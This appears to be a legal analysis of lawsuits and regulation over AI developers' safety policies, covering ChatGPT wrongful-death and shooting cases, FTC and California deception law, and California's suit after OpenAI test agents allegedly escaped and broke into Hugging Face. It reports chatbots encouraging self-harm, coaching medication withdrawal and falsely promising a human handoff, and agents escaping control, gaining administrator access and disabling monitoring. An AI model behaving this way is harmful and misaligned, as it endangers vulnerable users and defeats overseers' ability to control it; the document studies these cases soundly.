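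OpenAI can defend the change on the grounds that a person in crisis may feel abandoned if a chatbot refuses to talk, and that the 2024 text told the model to encourage the user to seek support. The jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer could have preferred conversation to refusal, and it couldn't decide that from the old rule alone. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It added that its terms of use barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited using it for self-harm. A published policy can thus help the defendant too, by supporting an argument that the user misused the product. That argument is weaker if the company knew that teenagers routinely ignored the terms.

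Bowen Wan's parents argue feasibility more directly. Their daughter, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, to nothing in about 25 days, and urged her not to tell her doctors. Under the Model Spec, users could not override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice had less authority. The parents conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed and chose to use it for copyright instead.

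The comparison shows that OpenAI could write a firm rule. Whether it could have made the model follow a medical rule is a technical question. A ban on medication advice would also have a bigger downside than the copyright rule. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and some of them have ordinary questions about a missed dose. The parents' case is stronger if they ask for a narrower rule, such as one requiring the model to refuse to plan withdrawal from a prescribed drug without a doctor. OpenAI's spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued.

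Plaintiffs in the other suicide cases make similar arguments. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they generally plead that OpenAI had safer designs available, including actually refusing to continue conversations about self-harm and guardrails that were already in use elsewhere. Zane Shamblin's family also alleges that ChatGPT told him it was handing him over to a human when no human was there. That allegation would fit negligent undertaking unusually well, because a person in crisis may stop looking for help if he believes it is already coming.

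### Accounts that OpenAI had flagged

*Doe v. OpenAI* is about what OpenAI's staff did after the company's own safety system flagged a user's account. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* reproduces much of the complaint. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce clinical-looking reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She says that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated it, and that an employee reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored it without restrictions. The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion".

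Doe reported the man to OpenAI that November. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

OpenAI's published Usage Policies play a supporting part in Doe's claim of negligent entrustment, which applies to people who hand something dangerous to a person they know is likely to misuse it. The textbook example is lending a car to someone who is drunk. Doe says she reported to OpenAI that the man was using ChatGPT in ways those policies prohibited. The policies help to show that OpenAI regarded such use as harmful, but a general ban on harassment doesn't show that it knew a particular user was harassing someone. The flag and Doe's report bear on what it knew about this user.

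The facts Doe alleges might also meet the stricter requirements for negligent undertaking. Restoring a closed account arguably increases the risk, unlike merely failing to help, and Doe could argue that she relied on OpenAI's promise if it led her to delay other steps to protect herself. OpenAI could reply that human review exists to correct mistakes by automated systems, and that a reviewer who restores an account is following the procedure. The contents of the conversations would then matter more than the wording of any policy.

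The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern OpenAI's decision not to call the police. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its system flagged conversations about gun violence. She opened another account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

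The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged her a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the company's leaders overruled them. Thirty complaints filed in September also allege that executives responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, made the decision, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision and denied that public relations played any role. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town for not reporting the account, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

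OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. The plaintiffs can argue that they did, and that the company therefore failed to follow its own standard. The investigators' alleged recommendation would be strong evidence for this. Or the plaintiffs can argue that the threshold was too high. For that they need evidence from outside the policy, such as what other online services report to the police, or testimony from an expert on threat assessment.

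Both arguments assume that OpenAI had a duty to the victims. By November there were 41 suits, including ones by the province and the school district. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to dismiss them. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife was among the victims, had invoked the duty that California law places on psychotherapists. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

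OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also claimed First Amendment protection for conversations with chatbots and argued that product liability law does not cover ChatGPT because it is a changing online service. OpenAI said that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school. The province and the school district, which opposed OpenAI's request to seal the account history, put the total at more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides are evidently counting different things.

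The comparison with therapists is imperfect because *Tarasoff* rested on a professional's relationship with a patient and training in judging danger. OpenAI's investigators allegedly made such a judgment too, but they were screening users of a mass-market service and would have had to report many harmless people to catch a few dangerous ones. A negligent undertaking claim does not depend on this comparison, but *Paz* is an obstacle to it because closing the first account did not obviously make Van Rootselaar more dangerous, and her victims could not have relied on reviews they had never heard of.

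After the shooting, OpenAI committed to notifying the authorities of credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Rule 407 should keep the plaintiffs from using that commitment to prove negligence. They could still offer it to rebut any claim that such notifications were impractical.

Reese Gourley, who survived the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT failed to escalate the gunman's conversations for human review (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*) and that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In one of the Florida cases, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman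 planned and had no duty to warn (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of a man who died in the attack has responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

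Florida precedent makes it hard to base a legal duty on OpenAI's own procedures. In *Pollock v. Florida Department of Highway Patrol* (2004), a driver died after hitting a stalled truck that someone had already reported to the highway patrol. The Florida Supreme Court held that a written manual may help a jury judge whether a defendant carelessly performed a duty that exists independently of the manual, but cannot create that duty. Courts are especially reluctant to hold public agencies like the highway patrol liable, but the reasoning applies naturally to a company's escalation policy.

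Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for risks applies to the shooting cases too. OpenAI can say it did not know about the Florida gunman, whereas in Tumbler Ridge its own review gave the plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. Courts could reduce the problem by also asking what the developer should have noticed, but they would then have to decide how closely a company should read its users' private conversations.

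### The coordinated California cases and the first rulings

California's state courts have grouped many of the claims about ChatGPT in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Coordination gives one judge control of the pretrial questions that the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. The plaintiffs' motion of November 2025 covered eight cases, including *Raine*, and the number had risen to twelve by the time of the order that followed a hearing in January, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Lawyers for another bereaved mother counted 18 in June, as Unpublished's *Canadian mother sues ChatGPT's owner, alleging AI chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicide* reported, and the Wan suit has since joined them. By early December 2026 no ruling appeared to have come out of the proceeding on whether the claims are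 legally sufficient, or on what use the plaintiffs may make of the Model Spec. (State attorneys general have brought their own suits, mostly under consumer law.)

Four of the first eight cases include a claim that doesn't depend on OpenAI's policies. The plaintiffs allege that the company violated California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which would let them rely on negligence per se. The Model Spec would then matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew and intended.

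Judges have issued a few decisions outside the coordinated proceeding, but the reported ones do not depend on a published safety policy. The *Soelberg* litigation concerns a former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's. Seeborg refused in April 2026, Legal Newsline reported, because whether the model encouraged violence towards others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. The decision was about two courts handling related cases at once, and Seeborg did not consider whether OpenAI had been careless.

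In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a role-playing chatbot, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let the negligence claim go forward in May 2025. Fathom, an organisation working on AI governance, attributes this to the allegation that the developers knew of the inherent risks and created a foreseeable danger by releasing the product anyway. Conway therefore relied on alleged knowledge, which an internal policy can help to prove, but she did not need a published policy to find the claim adequate. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. OpenAI is now disputing similar points in the shooting cases. Conway is a trial judge in Florida, so her order does not bind the courts hearing those cases.

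In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered on 3 December 2026 that the gunwoman's conversations with ChatGPT be released, apart from narrow redactions of material such as tactical advice on weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as a central issue in the cases, but has so far made no ruling on duty. Outsiders will be able to compare those responses with the rules OpenAI had published at the time.

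MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported that OpenAI has also asked Corley to send the dispute to British Columbia, where it says most of the witnesses and much of the causation evidence are located. She was due to hear the request on 17 December. If she grants it, Canadian judges would decide how much weight to give OpenAI's referral threshold, and the California precedents on internal rules would lose most of their importance to the case. The Florida suits are also at an early stage. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

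A March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube gives some idea of how a jury might hear this evidence. A Los Angeles jury found the companies negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her mental health from childhood. The judge had separated the companies' design choices, such as endless scrolling, from the content that other users posted, so the jurors could consider the design and the companies' internal documents about it. That separation is harder with a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the harmful words. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases will have to persuade a judge that those words result from design decisions, many of which OpenAI has written down in its Model Spec.

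## Safety promises as statements that can deceive

Unlike a negligence suit, which has to wait until someone is hurt, a deception case can begin as soon as a company publishes something misleading, because the misleading statement is itself the wrong. Such a case does not require an AI statute. If a developer tells customers that it supervises its experiments, that statement has to be true, even if the developer has no legal duty to supervise them.

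### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it must show to prove deception:

- Representation: the company made a claim, openly or by implication, or left out a fact that its other claims needed in order not to mislead.
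- Likely to mislead: a consumer who read the claim reasonably would probably come away with a false belief. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who did, or prove that the company meant to mislead.
- Materiality: the claim is likely to affect what people do about the product, such as whether they buy it.

The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. That presumption is a better fit for a statement that a chatbot is safe for children than for a statement about how a company tests unreleased models.

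The remedies for a first offence are weak. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency can no longer recover consumers' money through its usual route into federal court. Most cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company typically admits nothing but accepts requirements that often last twenty years. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties for each violation.

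California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff can sue on any one of these three grounds. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, whatever the company intended. It is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. It may be unfair even if it deceived nobody and broke no other law, and courts often decide this by weighing its harm against its usefulness. The state attorney general can seek penalties for a first violation without showing that anyone lost money. Private plaintiffs have had to show such a loss since voters changed the law in 2004.

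Developers had notice that laws like this one covered them. California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI states that companies that develop, sell or use AI have obligations under the state's consumer protection law.

California can probably regulate misleading claims that a developer makes about its own testing, even if they are part of a public debate about AI. The main precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Critics had accused Nike's suppliers of mistreating factory workers, and Nike defended the factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected these statements as part of a public debate. California's highest court held that they were commercial speech, which the state may regulate if it is misleading, because a company was making factual claims about its own operations to potential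 customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled. No court found Nike's statements false, but the 2002 ruling still governs in California. It probably would not cover a developer's opinion on when machines will surpass people.

### Privacy policies as the precedent

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises in this way since the late 1990s. Congress had passed no general consumer privacy law (and still hasn't), but websites had begun to post privacy policies voluntarily. The FTC treated these policies as representations. Its first internet privacy case, against the web-hosting company GeoCities in 1998, alleged that it had given others personal information that it had promised not to share without permission.

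Later cases show how broadly the FTC could read a short promise. In 2001 an employee of the drug maker Eli Lilly sent an email that revealed the addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders, many of them to take the antidepressant Prozac. The FTC argued that Lilly's promise of confidentiality implied reasonable steps to keep it, and that Lilly had failed to train or supervise the employee properly. In 2002 the FTC brought a case against Microsoft for allegedly overstating the security of Passport, its sign-in service, even though the agency did not allege any breach.

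A consent order can expose a company to large penalties later, as it did with Facebook. In 2012, the company settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. The FTC later accused it of violating the resulting order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

All of these companies settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's reasoning in their cases. AI safety promises also differ from privacy promises in who relies on them and who is harmed if they are false. People hand over personal data partly because of what a website promises, and they are the ones harmed if the promise is false. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer contains experimental models, and the victim of an escaped model may never have used the company's products. A defendant can therefore argue that the promise was not material.

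California's highest court considered a similar question in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the court accepted that some buyers care about where and how a company makes its products. Some of OpenAI's customers may also care about how it tests its models. The attorney general would still need evidence that they do, such as surveys or the company's own marketing research.

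### Three sentences under the test

Imagine that a developer's website contains the following statements:

- Aspiration: "We are committed to building AI safely and responsibly."
- Present control: "Our staff monitor every test of an unreleased model."
- Future conduct: "We will let an outside evaluator examine each new model before we release it."

A developer's statement that it aspires to safety will usually fail as the basis for a legal claim, because nobody could say exactly what the developer would have to do to make the statement false. Courts call such statements puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

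The best-known rulings on corporate ethics statements come from securities law, which lets shareholders sue over material misstatements that affected the price of their shares. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct. Shareholders argued that the code and the company's praise for it had misled them about management's ethics. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the claim in 2017, because a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" and does not imply that everyone always obeys it. The court also worried that otherwise every breach of an ethics code could become securities fraud.

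*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned statements closer to those in a safety framework. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with regulatory requirements, and its code of ethics stressed the importance of obeying the law. Regulators later found serious failures in its Medicare business and temporarily barred it from enrolling new patients. The federal appeals court in New York called the statements in the code "a textbook example of puffery" and found the others too generic for investors to rely on.

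These cases give a developer limited protection. The FTC and California's attorney general, unlike shareholders, need not prove that a company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Courts also judge vague and factual statements in the same advertisement separately. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar Satellite* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite company's boast of "crystal clear" pictures as puffery but allowed legal claims over the number of channels it had promised. Statements about safety can be factual too. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, a federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit that challenged the company's safety claims, including its published accident rates.

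The sentence about present control is much riskier for the developer, because it was either true or false on the day the company published it. The FTC brought a similar case in 2024 against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools, alleging that it had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In the developer's case, the word "every" makes the sentence false if staff missed a single test. One lapse in ten thousand would probably not be material, but regular unsupervised testing at weekends might be.

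A developer that makes a promise implies at least that it intends to keep it. If that intention was genuine and the developer changes its mind a year later, the promise was not a lie. But readers will also take a promise that stays on a website as a description of how the company currently works. A developer that promises outside evaluation, releases two models without it and leaves the promise in place is therefore misleading anyone who reads the promise afterwards.

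A developer can mostly avoid deceiving people by amending a safety promise before it changes the practice. The FTC limited this tactic for privacy policies in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented out data collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair because customers had handed over their data in reliance on the earlier promise. Customers rarely hand over anything comparable in reliance on a safety framework. A developer that openly withdraws a safeguard for future models has probably not deceived anyone, unless a customer signed a long contract because of that safeguard.

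Real safety frameworks contain all three kinds of sentence, often on the same page. Anthropic's statement that its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" would make a deception claim about those goals difficult. OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec would have a similar effect. Neither disclaimer would excuse a false statement about a test the company said it had already run.

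### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important test of this theory so far is California's suit against OpenAI, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The suit followed an incident in July, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. In September, Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported.

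In the introduction to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under "strict control" and with "constant oversight", but deliberately left out or removed the protections it builds into its released models. He alleges that OpenAI then ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. By OpenAI's account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

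Other allegations describe a wider pattern. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta has called these "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are losses of control the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Bonta cites OpenAI's own research too. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, and found a month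 later that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

If the evidence confirms the allegations, the claim about "constant oversight" looks much like the sample sentence on monitoring. The claim is specific enough for a court to check. According to NPR, OpenAI has also admitted since the attack that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. "Strict control" is vaguer, so OpenAI could call it an opinion.

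Both phrases are Bonta's summary, though, and OpenAI's exact published words will matter more. A sentence such as "we closely supervise our research" would be easier to defend than one claiming that staff watch every session. If OpenAI described its oversight accurately in 2025 but let that oversight lapse in 2026, the state would also have to show that the company repeated the description, or left it uncorrected, after it had become false. OpenAI is also likely to dispute that ordinary users cared how it tested unreleased models, and *Kwikset* and *Kasky* would help the state on that point.

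#### Whether the state relies on its frontier AI statute

The cover of the complaint lists two laws, the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. Press accounts of the suit also describe two claims, one under the UCL and one for public nuisance. The cover does not list SB 53, the frontier AI statute, which separately prohibits false statements about a developer's safety framework. SB 53 could still play a supporting role, because a plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the UCL without listing that statute on the cover.

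In February 2026, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). A prosecutor may prefer the UCL even when a newer law like SB 53 seems to fit, because judges have interpreted the UCL for decades and its ban on deceptive practices applies to any public statement a business makes about itself, including one outside its safety framework.

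#### Public nuisance

The second claim, public nuisance, does not require a misleading statement. Under California law, a public nuisance substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Polluting a river is a standard example. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to potential harm that outweighs the social value of testing that way.

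California courts have extended nuisance law before. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. But those companies had helped create a hazard that was still present in many houses. OpenAI can answer that the July intrusion is over and that a risk of future intrusions isn't yet a nuisance. The state would reply that the testing continues. If the state wins on this claim alone, the case will show little about the legal force of safety promises, since it could have made the same argument if OpenAI had never published any.

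#### What the state wants

California is asking for injunctions and civil penalties, and wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction would require OpenAI to have monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That would make the kind of oversight OpenAI allegedly promised a legal duty, and a court could punish the company for contempt if it failed to provide it.

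A judge would have to define the duty precisely. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security programme, because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do. California courts don't have to follow that decision, but they also require injunctions to be clear. An order to test models "safely" would invite the same objection, but an order to keep a named class of models off the internet would be specific enough to avoid it.

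The penalty is $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for every admitted loss of control, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000. But courts can count violations differently in deception cases. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by treating individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants as separate violations. If the judge in OpenAI's case counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, the total could be very large. The claim about OpenAI's public statements is therefore probably worth much more to the state than the other claim about its conduct.

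#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Attorney General Bonta disputes that last claim and accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence.

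If every leading company sometimes loses control of its agents, OpenAI can argue that its testing was no less reasonable than its rivals'. But that is no defence to the state's deception claim, because a company that claims constant oversight must have it even if its rivals do not. The later reports about other developers can't make an earlier assurance true, though they may reduce the penalties or the need for an injunction.

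No court has ruled on either claim. Bonta told TheWrap in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), so other developers have reason to watch how the judge treats OpenAI's statements.

### Florida and the other states

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, on 1 June 2026, over what the company told users about ChatGPT itself. In his announcement of the suit, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses the company of releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence "while falsely assuring users it was safe". He also alleges that OpenAI downplayed the chatbot's errors and suppressed internal safety warnings. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and names Sam Altman personally alongside five OpenAI entities,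 according to PPC Land (2026). Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

Materiality should be easier to prove in Florida than in California. Parents who let a child use ChatGPT care whether it is safe for children, while the Californian claim concerns experiments that they would never see. Falsity may be harder to prove, because a product can be safe for most users and dangerous for a few. OpenAI will probably argue that a general assurance of safety is either true or too vague to be actionable. Florida's case will be stronger where the state can point to a more exact claim, such as one about age checks or how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

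The Florida Attorney General's complaint also shows that, in a deception case, a company's public statements are easier to prove than its practices. Florida makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and all its other allegations "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they expect to establish later. Anyone can read what a company published, but to prove that its practice was different, a state needs subpoenas, disclosures in the lawsuit or employees who are willing to talk. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged its staff from raising safety concerns, which would make that proof even harder to get.

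By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They contend that the chatbot hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. Part of the alleged deception is that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable users. A court could accept that theory without considering OpenAI's published safety norms, so a victory for the states wouldn't necessarily help anyone trying to enforce a safety framework in court.

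Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, which runs role-playing chatbots, is closer to an ordinary case about a broken promise. The state alleges that the company told parents and minors the service was safe and age appropriate, and failed to disclose that its chatbots could claim to children to be real, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. "Age appropriate" is more definite than "safe", because a court can compare it with what the chatbots wrote to children of a given age.

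### The federal inquiry

In September 2026, an official confirmed that the FTC has its own inquiry into several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An inquiry is a demand for information, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The agency made similar demands in 2023, when it asked OpenAI for documents on whether the company had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

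If the FTC found that a developer had misdescribed its safeguards, it could use the same theory as in *Eli Lilly* and Passport. The case would usually end in a consent order, which would apply nationwide and might require regular outside assessments. California can obtain money sooner, but the FTC has more experience supervising companies for years after a settlement.

### A suit based on the developers' warnings

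On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued, a group of civil society organisations including Public Citizen brought a UCL case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking an injunction but no money. Both cases rely on what developers have published. Bonta argues that OpenAI's reassurances were false, while the organisations argue in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the developers' warnings are true.

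The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world". They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at roughly 25 per cent. They cite a document that Anthropic filed in November before a planned share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies know they cannot control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

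This is strong evidence of knowledge, for the same reason that an internal safety rule can show that a developer recognised a danger. It is weaker evidence that any particular business practice is unlawful or unfair. A company can believe that its industry is dangerous and still take reasonable care, and Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole, not the next Claude model. The plaintiffs also describe actual losses of control, and they will need these to connect the warnings to present conduct.

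They must also show that they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) by accepting that a group may sue if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter an unfair practice. A judge may still hesitate to supervise five of the largest AI developers, because California courts sometimes decline UCL cases that would require them to take over a regulator's work or settle complex questions of economic policy. Bonta's case concerns one company and identifiable assurances, so a court is less likely to decline it on those grounds.

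### Whether deception law rewards silence

These cases give a company's lawyers a reason to delete specific safety claims. A claim that staff monitor every test is the most useful to the public, but also the most likely to lead to liability. The lawyers will prefer "we are committed to robust monitoring", which gives a reader almost no information and is probably puffery. They may prefer to publish nothing, now that plaintiffs are using companies' warnings as well as their reassurances. California is already using OpenAI's reports on how its agents evaded supervision in its case against the company.

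A company that says nothing about a subject faces fairly little risk under the law of deception. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that such pure omissions were not actionable under the rule at issue, but that half-truths were. A company tells a half-truth when it discloses some facts but misleads by leaving out others. The FTC likewise seldom treats complete silence as deceptive. A developer that has never described its test environment therefore faces less legal risk of this kind than one that described it accurately but left out a serious weakness.

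Silence protects a developer less against other claims. The developer can still be sued for negligence or public nuisance if its model causes harm, and the FTC and the states can challenge an unfair practice even if the developer made no false statement. Customers such as hospitals and banks will often ask for written assurances about security when they buy an AI system, and a developer that refuses may lose the contract. But contracts protect the buyer, and a hospital has little reason to ask how the developer contains an experimental model that the hospital will never use.

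The main reply to the objection is that legislatures can require disclosure, which makes silence illegal. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. The statute has no enforcement provision, and LawAI expects the attorney general to enforce it through the UCL. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech and would expose trade secrets. According to The American Bazaar, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeded because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

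Disclosure laws do not always survive such challenges. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California statute, which required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. The court found that those parts probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to report how many tests a developer ran, or whether an agent escaped, is easier to defend than a duty to take a position on what counts as dangerous speech.

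AB 2013 also shows why a duty to publish is less effective against vagueness than against silence. It requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, so a developer might comply with a few general sentences. A law that only required developers to describe their approach to monitoring would have the same weakness, and some developers would copy the kind of language that caused the shareholders in *Cigna* to lose. To avoid this, the legislature has to require facts that a court can check, such as the proportion of test sessions that staff monitored or the date the company last tested its containment.

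Securities law already applies some of this pressure to companies that sell shares to the public. The document Anthropic filed before its planned share sale must disclose significant risks, and investors can sue over important facts that the company was required to include but left out. But these disclosures are for investors, who mainly want to know what could reduce the value of their shares. An escape that harmed outsiders but cost the developer little might not be important enough to report.

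## How company frameworks became statutory duties

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute called SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Three years earlier, no company had published such a document.

### From the first frameworks to Seoul

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens, and committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained above medium after safeguards.

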